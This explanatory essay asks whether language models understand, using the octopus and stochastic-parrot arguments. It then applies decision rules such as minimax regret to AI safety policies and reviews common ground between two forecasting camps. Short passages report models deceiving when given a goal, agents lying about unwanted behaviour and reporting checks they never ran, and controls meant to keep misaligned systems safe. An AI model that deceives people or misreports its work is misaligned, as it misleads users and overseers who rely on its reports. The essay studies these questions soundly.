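# Safety measures worth taking regardless of whether language models really understand

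## What the dispute about machine understanding is about

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do the coding tools and software agents many companies use. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program understands the language it processes. The disagreement has extended to public policy, because people often defend or dismiss safety proposals based on what they think the models "really" are.

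Two habits make the argument hard to follow. People use the word "understanding" for different things without saying which one they mean. They also tend to assume, wrongly in both cases, that anyone who thinks machines understand must expect catastrophe and that anyone who denies it must think the danger is hype.

### How a language model is trained and used

Developers begin by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common method, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. An automatic procedure then nudges the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable.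 The probability of a whole passage is the product of these predictions, as Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, sets out:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, the program picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

To turn a pre-trained model into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample instructions with good answers and on human ratings of its replies, and they connect it to search engines, databases and other software. These connections can greatly improve its performance. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites a coding model with access to public genetics databases that scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

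### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, is the best-known statement of the sceptical case. Bender and Koller separate form from meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker wants to get across by using e. To understand an expression in this grounded sense is to recover i from e.

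In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus, O, taps the underwater cable. O is hyper-intelligent and very good at spotting statistical patterns, but it knows no English and cannot see the islands. O eventually learns to predict how B will answer A, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

O manages small talk well, because small talk only has to be coherent. A then sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent in response to similar-looking messages. A may well accept this. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O can't offer any useful help. Bender and Koller argue that A had been supplying the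 meaning all along, because A naturally assumed that the replies came from somebody with intentions.

The argument is easier to follow with computer code. Suppose a model learns from all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without ever seeing what any of them does when it runs. Someone then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous, as they intended it to be. The text of the code does not contain the information the task requires, and more code of the same kind would not add it.

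Bender and Koller's argument combines a claim of principle with a prediction, and the two have held up differently. The claim is that a system with access only to form lacks the signal it would need to learn meaning, and the prediction is that such a system will fail at particular tasks. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, to complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". The answers included seven, six and ten, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This prediction soon proved wrong. According to work that Keller and Eisenmann review, GPT-3, the next model in the series, could solve word problems of the kind found in school exams.

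Bender and Koller's in-principle claim still holds, but it is narrower than often assumed, because they define a language model as a system that learns only by predicting strings of text. They allow that data pairing words with photographs, or with signs that a conversation succeeded, could teach a system some meaning. They also allow that a learner equipped to recognise unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input, would have partial grounding. A current product whose training included images, human ratings and the results of running code does not fit their definition. Their octopus thought experiment therefore cannot settle whether such a product has enough grounding to understand anything.

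In the original paper, Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else it would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A sceptic can give the second explanation after every success and so keep the claim of principle, but the claim then provides no prediction about what the machines will be able to do.

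### The stochastic parrot

The phrase that made the argument famous came a year later, when *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot", "stochastic" meaning governed by chance. The paper described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed" during training, guided by "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper, however, was about the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, the biases in text scraped from the internet, and the difficulty of documenting such large datasets. Its recommendations, such as weighing environmental impact before building a model, barely depend on a theory of meaning.

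Bender and a co-author, Margaret Mitchell, both published updates in 2026, which Salvaggio (2026) links to in a close reading of the original passage. In a Medium post in May, Bender clarified that the phrase is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, and conceded that models that learn from both images and text may understand in a very thin sense. This concession is consistent with what Bender and Koller had allowed in 2020. Mitchell explained that the phrase describes language models, not the larger AI systems that companies build around them, and defended it as a guard against reading a human mind into human-sounding text.

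If the phrase is taken as a description, no test score can refute or support it. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which Bender put the point more strongly, saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. If "chance" means that predicting the next token does not reward truth as such, the remark restates the description. If it means that models are right only as often as lucky guesses would be, the remark is false. PaperQA2, a research agent that Lin cites, answered questions about the scientific literature with 85.2% precision, against 73.8% for PhD-level experts with full internet access and up to a week per set of questions.

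### Understanding as competence

Defenders of machine understanding usually mean functional understanding, which is having internal states that let a system respond correctly across new situations, whatever those states are made of. Lin accepts that current models have substantial functional understanding within bounded domains but denies that they have human understanding, which on Lin's account involves a body and experience. This is consistent with Bender and Koller, because a system could have functional understanding without grounded understanding. Two people who agreed on every fact about such a system could still disagree about whether to use the word "understanding" for what it does.

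Keller and Eisenmann borrow a distinction between ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands if it performs well enough, and model-based accounts, which also require suitable internal representations of the world. A machine could perform well enough without having those representations, in which case it would understand on the first kind of account but not on the second.

Keller and Eisenmann mainly criticize what they see as two mistakes in arguments against machine understanding. The first is inferring that a model's processing is simple because its training objective is simple. Evolution, they point out, "rewards" only survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The second is treating cognition as all or nothing, so that a model's failure at any task humans can do proves that it lacks the ability entirely. Both points are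 fair, but they only rebut arguments against machine understanding. The evolutionary comparison shows that next-token prediction could produce understanding, but not that it has. Establishing that requires looking inside the models, as some researchers have begun to do. Keller and Eisenmann themselves conclude only that outright dismissal is premature.

A more bitter dispute is over which senses understanding requires. In 2021 the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas drew on Helen Keller's writings to argue that no single sense is necessary for people to form concepts, so a lack of sight or hearing does not rule out a language model forming them too. Bender and Katz (2026) object that the comparison dehumanises Deafblind people by likening them to something plainly not human. The argument also has a logical gap, because Keller had touch, and a teacher who spelled words into her hand while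 she felt the things they named. Her case shows that a mind can form concepts without sight and hearing, but not that it can do so without any contact with the world beyond text.

### Seven claims under one phrase

By 2026, "stochastic parrot" had become shorthand for several different beliefs. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim (2026), a researcher who thinks most of them are wrong, named seven and assessed how well each holds up.

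| Claim | What it asserts | Manheim's verdict | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | A model only records how often words follow one another | Dead | Yes |
| Optimization artifact | Apparent skill is brittle pattern-matching that collapses in unfamiliar conditions | Ill or dead | Yes, by testing on new problems |
| Frozen | A model cannot revise its beliefs | Dead | Yes, given a definition of "revise" |
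| Unreasoning | The internal process is of the wrong kind to be reasoning | Ill or dead | Only if the claimant says which process would count |
| Teleological | A model has no real goals | Ill | Only if the claimant says what would count as a goal |
| Social-normative | A model cannot answer for its statements, so it takes no part in reasoning | Caged and unkillable | No; it turns on the role society gives machines |
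| Spiritual | Some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul or consciousness, is missing | Unkillable | No, in most versions |

The Markovian claim is the easiest to refute. Before neural networks, language models estimated probabilities by counting short sequences of words. Schüle explains that this method couldn't be scaled up because ten-word sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 would require estimating nearly 10⁵⁰ quantities. A neural network instead learns a function that also covers sequences absent from its training data. Manheim finds the Markovian claim in the 2021 paper's definition of a parrot and reads that definition as describing only the older models, but grants that the paper as a whole argued well beyond it.

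Manheim is too quick to reject the claim that language models are frozen. Models do take in new information during a conversation and adjust their answers, which Manheim counts as revision. But their weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so Lin, who opposes the slogan that models are parrots, still lists the lack of persistent learning as a difference between models and people. The two sides need to agree on which kind of revision they mean before evidence can settle the matter.

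The brittleness claim has weakened the most. Keller and Eisenmann report that in 2025 models performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and they cite a growing body of evidence that models generalise beyond their training data. By March 2026, according to Manheim, models also reasoned at expert or genius level in research mathematics. A system could still be excellent at mathematics and unreliable in some other setting, so brittleness remains a question about particular tasks.

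The list of seven beliefs has no separate entry for grounding, the point of the octopus story, although Manheim mentions it in a footnote. Grounding is partly testable, since one can check whether a system picks out the right object in a photograph. But a sceptic may insist that picking out the object is not the same as meaning it, and evidence cannot settle that objection.

### A separate dispute about danger

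Whether models understand is a separate question from how capable AI will become, how soon, and how much harm it will do. The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* disagree on the second question, and no answer about understanding settles it. Anyone who argues that models are not very dangerous because they do not understand must also assume that serious harm requires understanding. But a program that breaks into a bank's computers does its damage whether or not its words refer to anything. Nor does it follow that models are very dangerous if they do understand, without a further premise about what the systems aim at, or about who controls them and what safeguards exist.

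People who worry about the risks of advanced AI are also not all on one side of the dispute about understanding. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading voice on the risk of losing control over advanced AI, praised the octopus paper. Manheim adds that Russell has also guardedly used the parrot phrase.

Even Bender, Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, now take different positions. According to Manheim, Bender considers artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people in every area, a con. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedic history of the term, Bender (2026) denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies, which would leave forecasts about it with no clear subject. Mitchell co-wrote a 2025 paper that advised against fully autonomous agents on safety grounds. Gebru, the computer scientist who shared first authorship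 with Bender, has argued against building general-purpose systems at all and focuses on the companies. Gebru spoke about the environmental toll of data centres on a podcast episode, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, which Duran (2026) introduces by asking whether the apocalyptic storyline is a marketing scheme. In an interview for Chinese readers, 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), Gebru warned that a "model out of control" must not become a company's excuse for escaping responsibility.

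Unlike Russell, Lin grants that models have functional understanding and names familiar risks. Lin writes that treating models as mere parrots understates the dangers of unreliability, scale and misuse. These are the hazards of an imperfect product in very wide use, and Lin can explain them without assuming that the machine has plans of its own.

Views that are logically independent can still be correlated in practice. Someone who thinks models are brittle has a reason to expect slower progress. Manheim reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once put the probability that current approaches will fail to reach general intelligence at about 90%, largely because models fail on unfamiliar problems. That estimate rests on the testable claim that models are brittle, not on whether they understand in the grounded sense.

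### Four ways understanding could matter to safety

Even if understanding does not decide how dangerous AI is, it can still affect safety in particular ways. The most familiar is that people over-trust fluent text. Bender and Koller recall that users grew attached to ELIZA, a very simple chat program from 1966, even though they knew it was a program. Such trust has led to legal cases. Lin describes one in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its chatbot, and another, *Mata v. Avianca*, which exposed citations to court decisions that an AI tool had made up. People can also trust AI too little. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

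Competence may also fail in new situations. The psychologist Tomer Ullman took a standard test of whether someone can track another person's false belief, in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, often failed to recognize that a person could now see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann compare this result with a later study, which found that many such errors disappear when the prompt spells out what transparency implies. That makes the failure look more like a gap in knowledge of the physical world than an inability to represent beliefs. For someone deciding whether to rely on the system, the cause matters less than the failure itself, which the original test did not reveal. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones are far stronger, so the size of the problem today needs to be measured.

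A third possibility is that a system pursues aims of its own or deceives people. Keller and Eisenmann report an experiment in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently recommended pointing to the wrong room, while an older GPT-3 model failed at deception even in simple scenarios. In the party game Werewolf, a system built on GPT-4 won as often as human players in the deceptive role. The experimenters supplied the goal in both cases, so the results show an ability to deceive but give little evidence of whether the systems are inclined to do so. Manheim points to research in which agents with more freedom persisted in unwanted behaviour and lied about it. A sceptic can call all of this imitation of the many liars in the training data, and may be right. Imitation can still harm the person deceived, because this route to harm requires only the functional sense of understanding.

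Finally, a system may have interests of its own, so people could wrong it by how they treat it. Understanding in the functional sense is not enough for this. The system would need to have experiences, or something else that makes its treatment matter for its own sake, and neither the octopus thought experiment nor skill at mathematics helps much in deciding whether it does. Anyone who proposes protections for AI systems themselves has to take a side on that question. Lin holds that current models have no consciousness and considers debate about their rights premature.

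## How to test whether a safety measure survives the disagreement

People who disagree about machine understanding can still support the same safety measure, provided the measure does not rest on a belief that only one side holds. A good test checks whether the argument for the measure contains a premise that one side rejects, and whether the measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only if one side is right.

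### Rewriting the argument

The test has five steps:

1. Write the case for the measure as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion.
2. Mark every premise that mentions understanding, aims or the pace of progress.
3. Replace each marked premise with a claim about observable behaviour that people on every side could check.
4. See whether the conclusion still follows.
5. Count what the measure would cost under each view, including the views on which the danger is small.

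Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to test a diagnostic chatbot on its own past cases before doctors rely on it. A sceptic might argue that language models do not understand what they read, that a system that does not understand will fail on cases unlike those in its training data, and that a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient. The sceptic would conclude that the hospital should run the trial.

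The first two premises have to be replaced because they mention understanding. The sceptic could instead use a premise that only describes behaviour: some models that passed a standard test failed it once an experimenter changed a single detail. Ullman's experiment with the transparent popcorn bag is evidence of this, although it used an old model and the hospital would want a newer example. If a good score on one set of cases does not guarantee a good score on another, the hospital still has a reason to test the model on its own cases. Someone convinced that models understand a great deal can accept the whole of the new argument.

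Other arguments fail when their premises are rewritten in behavioural terms. Suppose someone says that developers should stop training more powerful models because those models will soon surpass people, pursue aims that nobody intended and resist correction. One behavioural substitute is that models have deceived people when experimenters gave them a goal that called for it. That premise supports more testing, but it doesn't support a halt without a further claim about what later models will do, which is the claim people dispute. The belief about later models is a crux, meaning that someone who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion about the proposal.

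A substitute description can still attribute aims to the model. "The model lied about its work" does this because lying involves an intention to mislead. "The model reported passing a check that it had not run" describes the same event in terms a sceptic can accept.

A measure that fails the test may still be a good idea, since the contested belief may be true. There may also be another argument for the measure that doesn't need that belief. Someone could favour limits on very large training runs because of what the resulting models might do, or because of the electricity the runs consume, and only the first reason involves a theory about machines. One should run the test on the best argument for a proposal before concluding that it depends on the dispute, and the best argument may not be the one its supporters usually give.

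### Counting the cost

The first four steps can show that everyone has a reason to want a measure, but not that the reason justifies the money, delay and lost benefits involved. Each side can weigh these drawbacks very differently. Someone who expects a disaster will mind six months of testing much less than someone who expects a useful product.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that preparing for AI failures benefits many parties, while the burden falls on those who must slow development, narrow the use of their products or pay for standby capacity. Companies therefore invest too little in preparation. A measure can be good for society whether or not language models really understand, and still be bad for the company that has to carry it out, so anyone assessing a measure should state who bears the burden.

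This example uses invented numbers to show how the counting works. Each number measures overall benefit or harm to society in arbitrary units, with zero as the result of doing nothing new if AI turns out to be fairly harmless. The world could be in one of three states: AI systems are brittle, they are capable and people can control them, or they are capable and have aims nobody intended. A government has three options.

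| Option | Brittle systems | Capable, controllable systems | Capable systems with unintended aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Package of reporting and testing | 4 | 6 | −60 |
| Halt to training | −30 | −40 | −5 |

The figures for the package already include the burden of adopting it, which is 2 in every state. In the first two states, the package catches faulty products and ordinary accidents. In the third, it catches some of the dangerous behaviour early, but most of the harm still happens. The halt prevents nearly all of that harm, but in the other two states it sacrifices a great deal of value for no benefit.

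### Four rules for choosing

V(a, s) is the value of option a in state s. The simplest rule is dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The package dominates inaction, because 4 and 6 are better than 0, and −60 is better than −100. This result doesn't depend on how likely each state is, so it is useful when people can't agree on the probabilities. But dominance can't decide between the package and the halt, since each does better than the other in at least one state.

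Expected value does use probabilities. Multiply each option's value in a state by the probability p(s) of that state, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total:

EV(a) = Σ p(s) × V(a, s)

If p is the probability of unintended aims and the other two states are equally likely, the expected value is 5 − 65p for the package and −35 + 30p for the halt. At p = 10%, the expected values are −1.5 for the package, −10 for inaction and −32 for the halt. The package and the halt are equal at p = 40/95, so the halt has a higher expected value than the package once unintended aims are more than about 42% likely.

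This threshold would be about 38% if brittle systems were the only alternative to unintended aims, and about 46% if capable, controllable systems were. On these numbers, the choice depends mainly on how likely unintended aims are, and the dispute over whether AI is brittle or capable barely affects it.

Maximin needs no probabilities and selects the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are −100 for inaction, −60 for the package and −40 for the halt, so maximin selects the halt. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of climate economics, finds that maximin's choices are often too conservative. The options here can show why. If the halt were much worse and yielded −59 in every state, maximin would still favour it over the package, even though it would be only one point better in the third state and would be 63 points worse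 in the first and 65 points worse in the second.

Minimax regret, a rule that decision theorists credit to the statistician Leonard Savage, takes such lost opportunities into account. Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given state and what the best option would have yielded there:

R(a, s) = (max over b of V(b, s)) − V(a, s)

The rule is to find each option's largest regret and then choose the option for which that figure is smallest. In the original example the best available values are 4, 6 and −5, which gives these regrets:

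| Option | Brittle systems | Capable, controllable systems | Capable systems with unintended aims | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 4 | 6 | 95 | 95 |
| Package of reporting and testing | 0 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Halt to training | 34 | 46 | 0 | 46 |

The halt is again the better choice, with a largest regret of 46 against the package's 55. The margin is small and depends on invented numbers. If the package limited the harm in the third state to −50 instead of −60, its largest regret would be 45 and it would be the better choice.

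All four rules rank the package above doing nothing, but they disagree on whether it is enough. A measure is robust if it beats doing nothing under every serious view. Someone who believes the situation calls for a halt and someone who thinks a halt is absurd can both accept that the package is robust, and they can adopt it together while still arguing about the rest.

The agreement depends on the package being cheap. The package is worth 6 in the brittle state before subtracting its cost, so if it cost more than 6, people in that state would be better off without it and dominance would fail. At a cost of 7, for example, its values would be −1, 1 and −65. Anyone who gave the third state a probability of 3% or more would still expect the package to do better than nothing, because it gains 35 points there. Only people who were nearly certain that AI is harmless would reject it. At a cost of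 20, with the first two states equally likely, the package would beat inaction only for people who put the third state above about 37%. A measure with an uncontroversial argument behind it can therefore become as contested as a halt if it costs too much.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Three states and three options fit in a small table, but real policies face many more possibilities. The parties also often face deep uncertainty, meaning they cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the American research institute RAND Corporation, applies the same reasoning on a larger scale. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's purpose as reaching better decisions without first making better predictions.

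Analysts and the people affected begin by listing their goals, the available strategies and what they are unsure of. A computer model then simulates each strategy in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures. The analysts search the results for the conditions under which each strategy succeeds or fails. They use these findings to compare strategies and design better ones, which often include policies that change when an agreed trigger is met, and then repeat the process.

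Lempert illustrates the method with a choice between carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The original analysis compared taxes, subsidies, both and neither. Using a model with thirty uncertain inputs, the analysts generated 1,611 futures that all matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed as much as tenfold in their later emissions. Where climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, taxes alone did best, but only slightly better than the combination, which did best elsewhere. People with opposite beliefs about markets could see from this which belief would have to be true for their favourite policy to do best. The analysts then had a computer search for further futures that would contradict their conclusion, and it found no plausible ones.

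Mengesha argues for applying this approach to the rules that AI companies set for their most capable models. When the parties disagree about the risk, a policy that waits for an agreed forecast leads either to gridlock or to overconfidence in a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. That diagnosis fits the dispute about AI well. The method is harder to transfer, because AI policy has no models as well established as those climate economists use. For now, an analyst would have to work with written scenarios and rough scores, which can expose a plan's weak points but can't support precise rankings.

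A recent climate study shows how minimax regret can be used when models exist. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 climate-economy models by combining published components for economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best emissions path for each model, then tested every path in every model, a total of 10,000 combinations. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050. When they instead gave all the models equal probability and maximised expected welfare, full decarbonisation came nearly thirty years later.

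The difference arises because the losses are lopsided. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon led, on average, to about four times as much regret as emitting that much too little. In the worst cases the ratio was about fifteen to one. Minimising average regret also gave 2050, so the date did not depend on focusing on the worst case. Rennels and colleagues assumed that each path is fixed at the start, with no learning along the way, and no government is bound to follow their academic study. Minimising regret favoured fast cuts because the models contained large losses from slow ones, so the result does not support drastic action in general. Part of the disagreement about AI is whether its losses are similarly lopsided.

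Britain's electricity system operator, now called NESO, also uses the rule to choose grid investments. It compares them across several energy scenarios and picks the combination with the "least worst regret", another name for minimax regret. Years of argument over this practice have exposed most of the rule's weaknesses.

### Hidden costs of a "no-regret" measure

A measure that helps in every scenario usually still has some regret under the formula above, so officials are usually wrong to call such measures "no-regret". The package in the example has a regret of 55 in the third state, because a halt would have done that much better there. The package is better than nothing, but that is a low bar, because the money, staff and political attention it uses could have gone into something else.

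Analysts can partly answer this objection by subtracting the value of the best alternative use of the same resources from a measure's benefit. If the testers in the example would otherwise have done work worth 5 points, the total to subtract is 7 points, and the package no longer dominates.

The political risk is harder to handle. A government that adopts a modest package may feel that it has done its duty and become less willing to go further. Suppose that unintended aims are real, and that without the package the government would have a 60% chance of ordering a halt in time. The expected result is then −43. If adopting the package cut that chance to 30%, the expected result would be −43.5, and the package would have done slight harm in the case where it was supposed to help most. The package could also make a halt more likely, since reports of serious incidents could push the government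 to act. Which effect is stronger is a political question that people can study without settling anything about machines. Until someone has, anyone who calls a measure robust is assuming that it will not crowd out stronger ones.

Caution also means giving up benefits. In *CSNP*, a report for NESO on its planning methods, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) consider least worst regret too risk-averse for a grid that has to be built ahead of demand. People who expect great benefits from AI make the same complaint about safety rules. The reply is to include those benefits in the table, as the example does by counting 30 or 40 points against the halt for what it gives up.

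### Changing the menu

A stranger defect of minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on a third option that nobody wants. Suppose the government in the example adds a plan to speed up the use of AI, worth 15, 20 and −120 in the three states. The plan has a maximum regret of 115, so it would not be chosen. But it raises the best available value in the first two states, which increases the halt's maximum regret from 46 to 60. The package's maximum regret stays at 55, so the rule now selects the package instead of the halt.

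*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) calls this property "dubious". *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) proves that the problem is general. If an option is the best in at least one scenario, someone can make it win overall by adding another option to the list. *CSNP* (Dent, Wilson and Zachary, 2025), a companion note to the report by Palmer and colleagues, warns that interested parties could exploit this to get the result they want. In the example, opponents of a halt could defeat it just by proposing the plan to speed things up.

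*Maximin Safety* (2015), a comparison of rival decision rules, explains that adding an option that another one dominates cannot change a ranking by regret. Nor can any new option put inaction above the package. Raising the best value in a state adds the same amount to the regret of both, so the package keeps its leads of 4, 6 and 40 points. This objection therefore doesn't affect the finding that a measure beats doing nothing, but it can still affect the choice between the package and the halt.

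For that choice, Dent and colleagues recommend going back to expected value, under which a third option never affects the comparison between two others. They would deal with disagreement about probabilities by repeating the calculation with many different ones, which is called robust Bayesian analysis. Palmer and colleagues tried both methods on a problem with 32 combinations of grid projects and four scenarios. Raising the cost of one combination by £10 million (0.04%) in a single scenario changed the winner under least worst regret. It also changed the most frequent winner under the Bayesian method, but that method showed that the result was close, because the new winner won for only 57% of the probabilities they tried.

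NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review* had earlier defended the operator's least worst regret rule on the grounds that it needs no probabilities for the future, and that choosing these is subjective and open to abuse. The review also added a check that works well for AI policy, which is to calculate how probable each scenario would have to be for the recommendation to make sense. The 42% in the example is a figure of this kind. With it, people can hold their own view of the odds and see what they would have to believe to support a halt.

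### Deciding which views are serious

A measure is robust if it beats inaction under every serious view, so the result depends heavily on who decides which views are serious. Least worst regret, which doesn't use probabilities, has the same problem. Dent and colleagues call its apparent objectivity "illusory", because leaving a scenario out of the analysis amounts to treating it as impossible. The extreme scenarios matter most. Zachary proved that when the question is how much of something to build, and the costs follow the usual convex shape, two of the scenarios determine the answer and the others have no effect. In 2016 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, feared that a single scenario called "Gone Green" could lead the operator to recommend wasteful projects.

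The choice in the example depends just as much on which states are listed. If the government dismisses unintended aims as science fiction and deletes the third column, the package dominates the halt. If it keeps the column, it will choose the halt under minimax regret, however unlikely it thinks unintended aims are.

No formula can determine which views to include, but some ways of choosing are fairer than others. Each side can describe its own view, so that it isn't caricatured. Evidence can justify dropping a view altogether. For example, the claim that models merely record how often words follow one another is no longer a serious basis for policy. The Bayesian method has an advantage over a rule that treats every included scenario alike, because it can keep views that seem far-fetched but remain possible and give them a low probability.

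The list also matters less for the modest conclusion than for the ambitious one. If we delete any column from the example, the package still does better than inaction in the others. Only adding a column could change that, for example one for a world where reporting rules drive out small companies and leave AI in the hands of a few large ones. An opponent of the package therefore has to describe a believable world where it does more harm than good, and its supporters then have to score the package in that world too.

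## What people with opposing views have agreed to support

One way to find measures that both sides of a dispute support is to have them write a list together. Two groups with very different expectations of AI did this in November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They disagree about how far and how fast AI will change the world, so the views of critics who deny that machines understand anything need to be considered separately.

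### Two groups and a joint essay

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. They think that within a decade this could well produce superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any person.

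Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that before a more capable model affects society, a company has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to steer the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual effects even if capabilities improve quickly, and they doubt that an AI system could remove these obstacles by improving its own design.

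They also warn against looking for a midpoint between the two views. Each view is a connected account of what causes what, so someone who combines pieces of both may contradict themselves. If that is right, the groups can't resolve their disagreement by compromising on what they believe, and any agreement has to be about what to do.

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. The participants, who included Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the joint essay, and the other five revised it until it represented their views. This gives the essay an advantage over an outsider's summary, because neither side had to accept the other's description of its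 views.

Much of the essay is about "strong AGI", which the six define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, matching the best of them but working faster and more cheaply. All six agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would stop being one if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The *AI 2027* group thinks this will probably happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop through long experience in the real world, which would slow its development.

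### The policies and the reasons for them

The essay's first policy point is alignment, which means training AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations. The table splits this point into research and control, and shows how far the two sides share a reason for each policy.

| Policy | Same reason? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alignment research | Partly | Both hold that nobody has solved alignment. The *AI 2027* group considers a solution extremely important for strong AGI; Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful. |
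| Develop controls that work even on misaligned systems | Partly | Both want another line of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to hold; the *AI 2027* group expects it to fail as systems become superhuman. |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems | Yes, for now | Both distrust current systems. The *AI 2027* group might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that a system is safe. |
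| Require transparency, audits and reporting | Yes | Both want developers to show how they keep AI safe, and outsiders to check. |
| Build technical expertise in government | Yes | Both want officials to track AI, test models that bear on national security and coordinate defences. |
| Let AI spread through the economy | Yes | Both expect immediate benefits, practical lessons and better defences against attack. |
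| Watch for rapid progress in secret | Partly | Both think secrecy would obstruct oversight. Only the *AI 2027* group expects AI research to speed itself up explosively. |

The deepest disagreement is over whether people can control AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that this is possible and doesn't even seem particularly hard. The *AI 2027* group accepts the claim only for weaker systems. Both groups would fund the same research today, but they would disagree about whether to build a system that only the controls could keep safe.

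Narayanan and Kapoor support watching for secret progress as a kind of insurance. They don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, but they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. People can support monitoring for an event they consider improbable, provided the monitoring takes few resources.

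The six mostly explain in the essay why a measure would help, which covers the first four steps of the test in the previous section, but they don't estimate how large its downsides would be under each view. Publishing a safety report requires little of a developer. Regular outside audits during training could require much more staff time and cause longer delays, and the two groups might weigh those delays very differently.

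### How the forecasts have fared

The six also jointly forecast that in early 2029 the world would still look basically as it did in 2025, that strong AGI would probably not have arrived, and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently.

Progress in mathematics outpaced the forecast about science within about a year. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers) and proofs that separated major classes of problems in algebraic complexity theory. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked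 code to 76,000.

The forecast can be right only on a strict reading of "independently". VentureBeat points out that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so a defender could say that a machine discovers something independently only if it also chooses the problem and the approach. Most readers in 2025 would have taken the forecast to rule out much more modest achievements too, and on that reading it has been wrong about mathematics.

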